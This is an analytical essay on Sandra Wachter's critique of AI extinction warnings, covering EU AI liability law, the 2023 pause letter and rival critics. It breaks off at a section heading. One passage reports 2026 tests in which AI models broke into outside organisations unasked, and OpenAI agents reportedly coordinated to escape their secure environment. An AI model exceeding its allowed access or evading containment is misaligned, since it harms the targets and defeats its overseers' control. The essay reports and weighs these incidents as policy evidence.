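# Sandra Wachter's criticism of existential-risk framing in AI policy

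## The 2023 warnings about AI and Sandra Wachter's legal work

Sandra Wachter is an Austrian lawyer and Professor of Technology and Regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute. Her research deals with discrimination, privacy and automated decisions about people. Since 2023 she has also publicly criticized warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, saying they draw attention away from the damage AI already does.

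In this dispute, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance if people could never regain control of their future from machines. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already in use do, such as discrimination against job or loan applicants, misinformation, and pollution from powering data centres.

### The warnings of spring 2023

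In mid-March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, followed with an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which became known as the pause letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly.

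The letter presents the dangers as a series of questions. The first are whether people should let machines fill the channels of information with propaganda and whether to automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones. The later questions concern nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace humans, and the loss of control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear. Propaganda and lost jobs are much closer to present harms than to existential risk, and several of the letter's proposed remedies would help people whom AI harms today: new regulators, outside audits, watermarks on synthetic content and "liability for AI-caused harm". By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading computer scientists, and the businessman Elon Musk.

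Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, also warned about the technology at the start of May 2023. After leaving Google, he told The New York Times that he feared widespread false images and text, upheaval in the job market and, in the longer term, machines that threaten humanity.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three companies that build the most advanced systems. The statement called for no particular law or measure and mentioned no present harms. In its *AI Extinction Statement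 Press Release* (2023), however, the center wrote that it was crucial to address the harms people already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation among the immediate risks. The organisers presented the two concerns as compatible.

### Wachter's research on automated decisions

Wachter and several other scholars objected to these warnings, and her reasons draw heavily on her training. She studied law at the University of Vienna, worked as legal counsel in the Austrian health ministry, and completed a doctorate in 2015 along with a master's degree in social science at Oxford. In March 2025 she took up a second chair in Potsdam while keeping her chair at Oxford. The Potsdam appointment came with a Humboldt Professorship, a German award that the University of Potsdam (2024) valued at 3.5 million euros.

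Much of Wachter's early work is about what a company owes a person about whom a program has made a decision. In 2017 she argued with the philosophers Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, did not contain the right to an explanation that many people had read into it. With Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell, she then proposed a form of explanation that companies could give without revealing how their programs work or giving up trade secrets. This counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. For example, a bank might tell a customer that it would have granted the loan if her income had been 5,000 euros higher, which is information she can use or dispute. Google adopted the approach in TensorBoard, a tool engineers use to inspect machine-learning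 models.

Wachter then moved from explanations to the wider question of who is responsible for the damage AI causes. Her fullest treatment is *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (Wachter, 2024), an essay on three pieces of European law. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of AI systems, sets duties according to the risk of the use. It prohibits a few practices and places conditions on "high-risk" uses, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. Wachter objects that the regulated companies do most of the checking themselves. A provider (a company that puts an AI system on the market) can avoid most of the duties if it concludes from its own assessment that its system poses no significant risk. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. But even when the exemption doesn't apply, providers of systems for recruitment and most other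 high-risk uses certify their own compliance and need not publish the assessment. Providers must also examine their data for bias, yet the Act neither defines bias nor sets an acceptable level of it. Standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details, and industry representatives make up most of their working groups.

Wachter also criticizes the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The heaviest duties apply to models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which in mid-2024 probably covered only three model families. She objects that bias, misinformation and invented facts occur in smaller models too. Otherwise the Act relies largely on disclosure, which she compares to telling villagers that their well contains lead and leaving them to buy filters.

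Wachter blames the law's final form on lobbying by large technology companies and by member states. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy threatened to vote against the whole Act unless negotiators cut back its provisions on generative AI. In her account, the French company Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied heavily for this. She does not include talk of extinction in this explanation, though she later blames such talk for distracting lawmakers.

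Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, apply a similar analysis to what they call careless speech by chatbots. *Do large language models have a duty to tell the truth?*, a talk abstract published by the University of Bristol, describes this as answers that sound plausible and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. One such answer may do little damage, but the worry is that millions of them gradually degrade what a society knows, so for Wachter a present harm can also be slow and very large. The three looked for a duty of truthfulness in EU human rights law, the AI Act, the rules for online platforms and the liability directives. They found only limited duties tied to particular sectors and proposed a new legal duty for the companies that provide language models, according to the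 Royal Society's announcement on Scimex, *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*. Wachter told the University of Oxford (2024) that current rules encourage developers to reduce their liability and maximise profit rather than make the technology more truthful.

### A rejected job applicant

Wachter writes of "accountability gaps" in these laws, where an AI system harms someone who has no legal means of holding anyone responsible. Suppose a woman applies for an engineering job. The employer ranks applicants with a program that its developer trained on the records of people hired by engineering firms over the past decade, most of them men. The program has learned to favour CVs that resemble those of past recruits. It has no field for the applicant's sex, but it marks down CVs that mention a women's football club or show a career break. The woman receives a polite rejection. In 2018 it became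 public that Amazon had built a recruitment program with much the same fault.

The applicant can complain only if she knows that something went wrong. She can't learn from the refusal that a program ranked her, or that it ranked men with similar records higher. Wachter considers this a basic weakness of any law that relies on complaints, because people often don't know that a program has discriminated against them. She does welcome one late addition to the AI Act, a right to an explanation when the output of a high-risk system seriously affects someone. But a true explanation may not expose the bias. If the employer correctly told the applicant that two more years of experience would have put her on the shortlist, she still wouldn't learn that a man got an interview without them.

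If an applicant suspects sex discrimination, her best claim is against the employer. EU equality law forbids sex discrimination in recruitment and eases the burden of proof. Once she shows facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. With a ranking program, the most useful facts would be figures on how men and women with comparable qualifications fared, but the employer and the developer hold those figures, so she lacks the evidence to use her right. The employer may also reply that the program passed a test for bias, but Wachter reports from her earlier research that thirteen of the twenty most popular tests do not meet the standards of European and British discrimination law, partly because most such tests come from the United States, where the law is different.

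The applicant may have no claim against the developer even with perfect evidence. The natural basis would be the Product Liability Directive, under which manufacturers pay for damage that defective products cause. The EU revised it in 2024 to include software, and the revision applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and loss of data, but discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not create liability. Wachter gives a nearly identical example, in which a faulty algorithmic decision that denies someone a job interview falls outside the directive. Even if the program had caused damage the directive covers, the applicant would still have had to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The developer would have to disclose evidence, but Wachter expects it to be so technical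 that few claimants could use it without expert help. A court may presume a defect in some circumstances, for instance if the developer withholds the evidence.

Wachter calls neutral data "a fantasy" and wants the law to treat every system as biased until its provider shows otherwise with published test results. For liability, she proposes either a no-fault rule or a real reversal of the burden of proof, and a definition of harm that includes discrimination and lost income. She also doubts that compensation is enough, because a large company can budget for it, and would add compulsory redesign, outside audits and temporary bans. These proposals would help the applicant a good deal, but they would also make a developer answer for decisions that an employer made with its product. It is harder to decide how a court should divide the blame between the two than Wachter acknowledges in the essay.

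### The liability proposal and the AI Act since 2024

The European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let the applicant ask a court to make the employer or the developer disclose evidence about the hiring program. If they refused, the court would have presumed that they were at fault. Wachter thought the draft far too weak. The applicant would still have had to prove that the program's output caused her loss. Violations of fundamental rights counted as damage only as far as national law allowed. Those rights mostly bind the state, although the EU's highest court has extended them to private parties in a few areas, including workplace discrimination. The draft also covered only fully automated decisions, so the applicant would have had no claim under it if a recruiter had glanced at the ranking before sending the refusal.

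The Commission announced in February 2025 that it meant to drop even this draft, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the directive would have led member states to apply the rules in different ways, Euronews (2025) reported. Wachter had warned of the same fragmentation a year earlier, though she wanted stronger rules in response. Some members of the European Parliament, including the German conservative Axel Voss, had pressed for the work to continue. But according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a summary of the file's history, its internal market committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary, an objection that,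 like the Commission's, had nothing to do with extinction.

The AI Act remains in place, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which European Union lawmakers adopted that July, delayed its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The regulation also adds a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, so lawmakers are still acting on present harms.

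The delay hurts the rejected applicant because it extends to the provisions that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is doubtful that she could rely on her right to an explanation before December 2027. She may not be able to afterwards either. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market by that date unless its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers further copies of the same model. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply, but a private employer can keep using an old, unchanged hiring program without a deadline.

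## What Wachter said about extinction warnings in 2023 and 2026

Wachter joined the dispute about extinction on 15 May 2023 with a short comment, *No need to wait for the future* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023). She and Mittelstadt were replying to the pause letter and to Hinton's warnings of two weeks earlier, which had reminded them of "sci-fi blockbusters". They asked readers to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and to attend to the problems of today. The first example in the comment is a hiring program that favours men.

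Wachter and Mittelstadt sum up the pause letter in one sentence, as a warning of "profound risk" to humanity and a call for a temporary halt. Their summary omits the letter's nearer-term worries and the remedies it proposed that Wachter also wants. Hinton's warning also covered nearer-term dangers. Wachter and Mittelstadt were answering the most speculative part of both warnings.

### The claims of May 2023

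In their May 2023 comment, Wachter and Mittelstadt make three separate claims. They say AI already worsens discrimination and misinformation and damages the environment. They deny that it is on a path to machines that can "surpass and supplant human intelligence", and doubt that such machines are possible at all. They also argue that dwelling on imagined catastrophes draws attention away from the dangers AI poses now. Other versions of this diversion claim concern money and law-making, but here the two write only about attention.

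Any of these claims could be true without the others. Legislators might neglect job applicants while laboratories were building machines that outthink people. Or such machines might never come, and warnings about them might still make no difference to what legislators did. But the argument is much stronger if the claim about capability is right, because time spent on a fictional danger is wasted and nobody has to weigh it against other dangers. If extinction is possible, a warning might be justified even if it drew some attention away from hiring programs, and a critic would have to say how much attention each danger deserves. Wachter and Mittelstadt don't attempt this comparison. They give no reasons for their view of where AI is heading, and they name no law, budget or public debate that suffered because of talk about extinction.

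Most of the comment is about present harms. One example is a recruitment program that prefers men for a computing job because it has learned that most computer experts are men. For misinformation, the comment cites Stack Overflow, a website for software developers, which banned answers written by ChatGPT because they looked human but were "more often than not incorrect". This is closer to what Wachter later called careless speech than to propaganda, because the answers were confidently wrong without anyone needing to intend deception.

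In their environmental examples, Wachter and Mittelstadt write that computing now causes more emissions than aviation, and that a medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. The aviation comparison covers all computing, from phones to bank servers, and they don't estimate AI's share, so it is weak evidence about AI itself. The water figure is plausible. It is about 1.36 million litres, if the gallons are US gallons. Evaporating a litre of water removes roughly 2.4 megajoules of heat, so that amount could remove up to 38 megawatts continuously, a reasonable load for a fairly large data centre. Cooling towers also discharge some water without evaporating it, which would make the true load lower. They add that nobody can be sure of the full environmental impact, because the necessary data is not public.

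### The "Terminator scenario"

On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement appeared, Bloomberg reported Wachter's reaction to it. According to *Oxford Professor Says AI Threat Is Bias, Discrimination, Environmental Impact*, a PYMNTS article based on the Bloomberg story, she contrasted a "Terminator scenario" that may or may not happen in a couple of hundred years with bias, discrimination and environmental damage, which are measurable and "right here, right now". "Let's focus on people's jobs being replaced," she said, complaining that the Terminator scenario was completely sidelining such matters.

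Two weeks earlier, she and Mittelstadt had doubted that machines could ever surpass human intelligence. She conceded to Bloomberg that the catastrophe might happen, but said it was centuries away. PYMNTS reports no reason for that estimate.

Her point about measurement has some force. An auditor with access to the records can count how many women a hiring program rejects, and nobody can measure the risk of extinction in a similar way. But that access is often missing. Wachter's own legal work shows that the rejected applicant can't get the employer's figures. A danger can also deserve precautions without being measurable. Governments prepare for nuclear war, one of the comparisons in the extinction statement, without data on how often it destroys civilisations. Her example of jobs also doesn't fit well with the contrast she was drawing, because in May 2023 the mass replacement of workers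 by AI was still largely a forecast. PYMNTS describes the loss of millions of white-collar jobs as something people feared AI could cause.

The article also quotes Wachter's figure for the cooling water of a mid-sized data centre as 360 gallons a day, a thousandth of the figure in the Oxford comment. That is about 1,400 litres, enough to remove about 38 kilowatts of heat, the output of a few racks of servers. The word "thousand" was almost certainly lost between the interview and the article, so the Oxford figure is the better one to use.

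In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Mittelstadt objected to its focus on frontier AI (the most capable models) and on long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. In *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment' or largely symbolic* (Science in Parliament, 2024), he complained that this focus meant ignoring an "exceptional portfolio" of research on AI ethics, regulation and safety, and he asked why governments were so reluctant to regulate risks they already knew how to address. He was speaking for himself, so his comments don't show what Wachter thought of the summit, but she has since made a related complaint that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers.

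### Public subsidies and private warnings in 2026

By the summer of 2026 Wachter was writing mainly about what the public gets in return for supporting the AI industry. *Rethinking EU AI policy* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) calls the public a shareholder of AI companies "in all but name". The public supplies tax breaks, money, land, water, electricity and data, and gives up protections when governments weaken privacy, labour or environmental law for the industry's benefit. Wachter made the same case under her own name that July in a Computer Weekly article, *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*. She compares the companies to Perseus, who passes for a self-made hero although the gods lent him his sword, shield and winged shoes.

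Wachter's remedy is for policymakers to make a company predict measurable benefits for people's happiness before granting or extending it a subsidy, and then to hold it to that prediction. The paper behind both texts, *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy* (2026), takes three conditions of happiness from psychology: close relationships, competence and autonomy. Wachter and her colleagues think AI endangers all three, because chatbots that imitate empathy can replace human company, students who rely on generative AI may lose skills, and flattering chatbots keep people online.

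Wachter writes in the July article that AI systems pose "severe and uncertain risks for society". The Institute for Ethics in AI's announcement of her November seminar on the paper uses a stronger phrase, "severe and highly uncertain risks". The examples in Computer Weekly are discrimination, lost access to legal remedies, damage to health from weaker environmental law, and higher utility prices in Ireland, where demand for electricity and water already exceeds supply. Neither that article nor the June post mentions extinction, so these phrases should not be read as referring to it. Both attribute the neglect of these harms to enthusiasm for economic growth, and the article also attributes it to the wish to win "the AI race". The Oxford Internet Institute also lists comments she made to the Financial Times on 9 July for an article on how biased language models could influence public opinion,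 so she was still interested in misinformation.

That September, people inside the AI companies renewed the extinction warnings in much blunter language than the 2023 statement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report his claim that AI developers sincerely believe their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees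 were generally more concerned.

Marks was posting in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that unless companies spent more time on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year (ABC News, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*).

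These people know their companies' unreleased models, but many of them also stand to gain financially if the public thinks those models are powerful. VandeHei and Allen report the suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The suspicion is harder to apply to Coxon than to the executives, because he gave up his job and denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. It is also harder to apply to Hubinger and Marks, because admitting that the company can't yet control what it is building would be an odd way to promote it.

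Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) returned to the subject on 20 October in *AI's existential crisis*. According to Oxford's one-sentence summary, they argue that the public pays for AI and supplies what it runs on, so it should ask for more than a promise of economic growth from companies that call their own products an existential risk. Wachter had made the same demand in July, but here it is tied to the companies' warnings. Someone who believes the warnings could make this demand because the public is paying to be put in danger, and someone who thinks they are hype could make it because the public is paying for a sales pitch. The summary therefore doesn't show whether Wachter and Mittelstadt have changed their minds about extinction since 2023.

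### Her forecasts and the AI of 2026

Even in 2023, the comparison with science fiction conflicted with what many specialists believed. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. But the survey records opinions, and events since then are a better test of what Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote about the direction of the technology.

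Nolan reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its AI models. The company added that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the most capable one it had released by then.

OpenAI also makes ChatGPT, whose wrong answers Stack Overflow had banned. Little more than three years after Wachter and Mittelstadt denied that AI was on a path to surpass human intelligence, OpenAI had a model that could make new discoveries in mathematics. This is strong evidence against their claim, which was about where the technology was going, not how good it was in 2023.

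They might answer that solving problems is not intelligence. They put "intelligent" in quotation marks, and no proof could refute the view that only a conscious or understanding being is intelligent. But read that way, their claim has little to do with danger, which depends on what a machine can do. A better defence is that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check each step of a proof and discard the failures. There is no such check for governing a country or winning people's trust. They also wrote "supplant", which would take far more than superiority in mathematics.

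Wachter's timeframe of a couple of hundred years was for catastrophe, not for capable machines, so an AI breakthrough in mathematics doesn't directly contradict it. The breakthrough does undercut the most obvious reason for such a long timeframe, that machines would need centuries to become capable enough. It isn't evidence about whether capable machines would stay under human control.

Several security tests in 2026 are relevant to whether people can control AI. In July OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had hacked the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Within days Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC News. In September Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. According to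 Millar, OpenAI's agents coordinated over several months to get out of their secure environment and called themselves a "collective".

Marks cited such break-ins in his September posts. He wrote that nobody had asked the models to do this, and that researchers still have no reliable way to align them, only methods that "can nudge AIs towards better behavior". According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, though both were reportedly also working on more powerful models.

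These break-ins had real targets, and investigators could trace what the models did. By the standard Wachter set in 2023, they are present, measurable dangers, so it is no longer reasonable to treat loss of control as purely a subject for films. Her legal research also deals with questions like who should be held responsible for the damage at Hugging Face.

The break-ins were far from threatening human extinction. They happened in tests of hacking ability, and people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The models went beyond their assigned tasks, which is far from planning against humanity. To wipe out humanity, an AI would have to keep going while people tried to stop it, and would need a way to kill on an enormous scale, which access to a company's servers does not provide.

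Nobody can calculate the probability of such an outcome from a mathematical breakthrough and a handful of break-ins. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement, and VandeHei and Allen urge their readers to take the warnings seriously but concede that these are "impossible to validate or appraise". Wachter's estimate of a couple of hundred years was also a personal judgement, and it fits the events of 2026 less well than Hubinger's does.

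## How her view compares with other critics of extinction warnings

Other scholars and campaigners have objected to the same warnings without relying on a forecast like Wachter's, and some accept that future AI could be extremely dangerous. These critics disagree about how talk of extinction does harm and whether AI companies intend that harm.

### Who answers for what AI does

The pause letter cited work by four of the earliest critics. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. The title compares these models to parrots because they string words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld quotes the four accusing the letter's authors of "fearmongering and AI hype".

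They argue first that phrases like "powerful digital minds" lead readers to imagine a conscious being behind a chatbot's text. Readers then trust its answers too easily and hold the program responsible when something goes wrong. The four replied that accountability lies "not with the artefacts but with their builders". *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, calls for regulation to ensure transparency and accountability and prevent exploitative labour practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they also agreed with some of the pause letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought the hype overshadowed them.

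Wachter's legal research rests on the same idea of responsibility, and it shows how hard the idea is to apply. The rejected job applicant's best claim is against the employer, who did not build the system. In its summary, DAIR blames the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, which includes employers, but it does not say how to divide the blame between employer and developer.

In 2023, Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote only about extinction warnings diverting attention. Gebru and her co-authors argue that talk of powerful machines also changes whom people blame, which could happen even if newspapers gave extinction risk and present harms equal space.

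Bender is as sceptical about what AI can become as Wachter was in 2023. Hanna and Bender (2024), in *AI Causes Real Harm*, argue that language models match patterns in text and have no understanding of it, "let alone the ability to reason". They compare ChatGPT to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question. This comparison has aged badly, since such a toy could not have produced the new mathematics that OpenAI's model did in 2026. The argument about accountability doesn't depend on the comparison, however, because somebody built and ran the models that broke into Hugging Face's servers, whether or not those models understood anything.

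### Who gains power

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial against "doomsday talk", and the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies AI's social consequences, republished an extract. The editorial argues that if governments picture AI as an all-powerful machine, they compete to have it first, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It adds that a real arms race in military AI is meanwhile raising the risk of a catastrophic war, which gets less discussion than a machine takeover.

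Fear of a technology can also push governments towards agreements. Nuclear weapons led to an arms race and to treaties limiting it, and the signatories of the pause letter asked for a verifiable halt. Wachter has also blamed the wish to win "the AI race" for the neglect of present harms, but she doesn't say that warnings of extinction caused the race.

The editorial's example of war also blurs Wachter's distinction between present harms and extinction. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher whose work the pause letter cited, has argued that AI already in use could influence decisions about nuclear war and climate change. On that view, AI can add to existential risk long before it matches human intelligence.

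*Nature*'s other complaint is that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Wachter and Mittelstadt make a similar point when they note that "a litany of experts" had warned of present risks for years. But the signatories of the extinction statement were more varied than the complaint suggests. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, say that more than 100 of them were AI professors, and The Herald names Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Edinburgh who specialises in AI ethics. AI professors are still technologists, though, and the complaint is stronger when made on behalf of lawyers and people whom AI systems have harmed.

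The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied to the extinction statement on the day it appeared. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they argue that a technology's greatest dangers have usually come from people who used it to gather wealth and power. They say a "rogue human" with AI's help could do anything a rogue AI might one day do, and much sooner. They add that the industry leaders who signed the statement were in the best position to gather such power, and that the regulations those leaders proposed would give them more of it.

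Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. If they believed that runaway AI was some way off and needed an unpredictable scientific advance, more urgent risks should come first. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories held the second belief. They added that if a society won't deal with the risks it already has, there is little reason to be confident that it will deal with future ones.

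Lazar and colleagues' case has held up better than Wachter's as AI has advanced, because it never ruled out the danger. They granted that the advances of 2023 had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely, and they wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. But their guess about what the signatories believed no longer fits the people now giving the warnings. Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, and Coxon spoke of the end of this one. For anyone who shares those fears, the essay's own reasoning leads to shutting the data centres. Marks said companies keep building because they fear less responsible competitors. That may explain why a frightened executive doesn't stop alone, but not why that executive wouldn't ask governments to take over all the laboratories at once.

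### The charge that companies want the distraction

*Nature*, like Lazar and colleagues, describes how extinction warnings benefit companies, but does not claim that companies give the warnings for that purpose. That accusation comes from Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions.

Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with the tobacco industry in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to keep asking for more evidence rather than fight the findings about smoking directly. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives instead play up a danger that hasn't happened, which even the nuclear industry never tried. In Kayser-Bril's view, warnings about the end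 of civilisation make discrimination and deepfakes look small. They also suggest that the systems are so powerful that perhaps only their makers can control them, so politicians settle for voluntary rules.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He adds that she went on to push for a weaker AI Act, and that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused.

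Each of these facts has another possible explanation. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the documents and the speech, which gave officials a separate reason to reconsider. Wachter herself blames lobbying for the weaknesses of the AI Act. Executives might also have failed to pause because none would stop before their rivals did. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and "pushed ahead". In a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and object only to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives.

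Other critics make the charge with less hesitation. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni says the extinction statement is a way for companies like OpenAI to divert public attention from consent for data use, the legality of their systems and the false information those systems produce. After the renewed warnings of September 2026, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, sees the warnings as a way to advertise the technology's power.

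Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds to all of these critics. He points out that experts with no AI company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics according to Alexander, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him 2 million dollars in shares. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, runs an AI company worth 3 billion dollars but says he isn't worried.

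Alexander's evidence is very hard to reconcile with the idea that companies invented the fear. Hanna and Bender might reply that industry pays for much academic research on AI, but that wouldn't explain why some people gave up money to speak out. Even critics of the industry have moved towards accepting that its fear is sincere. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry imposed the extinction story on the public, but thinks its leaders now seem to believe their own myth.

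Sincere people can still use a warning to their advantage, so the more modest charge of opportunism still stands. But if companies wanted the warnings to prevent binding law, the warnings have not worked well. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, describe the Californian bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill would have created an oversight board, compulsory safety tests and legal liability for large AI companies. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Its critics said that it steered the debate towards speculative threats, but it would have imposed the kind of legal duty that Kayser-Bril says companies were trying to avoid.

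A bad motive would not make a warning false. A vaccine manufacturer profits when people fear a disease, but the disease may still be deadly. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, recommends that decision-makers filter out attacks on the motives of people who warn of danger, unless the attack "bears on the credibility of the advice". Under that exception, Hubinger's interests are relevant to how far anyone should trust his 10 per cent estimate, but much less relevant to the break-ins, which had victims outside the companies that built the models.

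Wachter's own words contain little of this charge. The closest is in Benzinga's *AI Terminator-Style Threat-To-Humanity Warning Labeled As Dramatic Publicity Stunt For Funding*, which quotes her calling the extinction statement a "publicity stunt". Benzinga adds in its own words that the stunt was meant to attract funding. Bender similarly called it "a media stunt" in Vice, but she also said its purpose was to focus the public and policymakers on science fiction. Wachter accuses the organisers only of wanting publicity, as the organisers of any open statement do. In her May 2023 comment, she alleges no motive. Her diversion claim is about effects, which would be the same if every signatory were honest, so Alexander's reply doesn't address it.

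### Measurable harm and enforceable law

Wachter's remedies are closest to those of Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute. In the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Myers West objects that the pause letter distracts from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Wachter has worked out in much more detail what that enforcement would require. Gebru and her co-authors ask for transparency, but Wachter thinks disclosure does little without a rule about who pays.

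Lazar and colleagues ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants "god-like AI" at all, and they propose institutions that reduce existing risks and can adapt to new ones. A liability rule can't provide what they want, because people can claim damages only after someone has suffered harm, and nobody could do so after an extinction. Wachter also proposes outside audits and temporary bans, which would take effect earlier. She had harms other than extinction in mind, but governments could use these measures against a dangerous model as well as a biased one.

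Wachter is also unusual in stressing that present harms can be measured. The other critics could hardly adopt measurability as a test, because nobody has a good measure of an arms race or of how much power a few companies have gathered. Careless speech, one of Wachter's own concerns, is also hard to measure. Hiring bias is much easier to measure, which makes it a good subject for enforceable law.

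## Replies to Wachter's argument and the evidence on diverted attention

Nobody concerned with existential risk appears to have answered Wachter by name. Several people have answered the claim about diverted attention, which she shares with most of the other critics, and their replies apply to her argument to the extent that it relies on that claim.

### Dealing with both dangers

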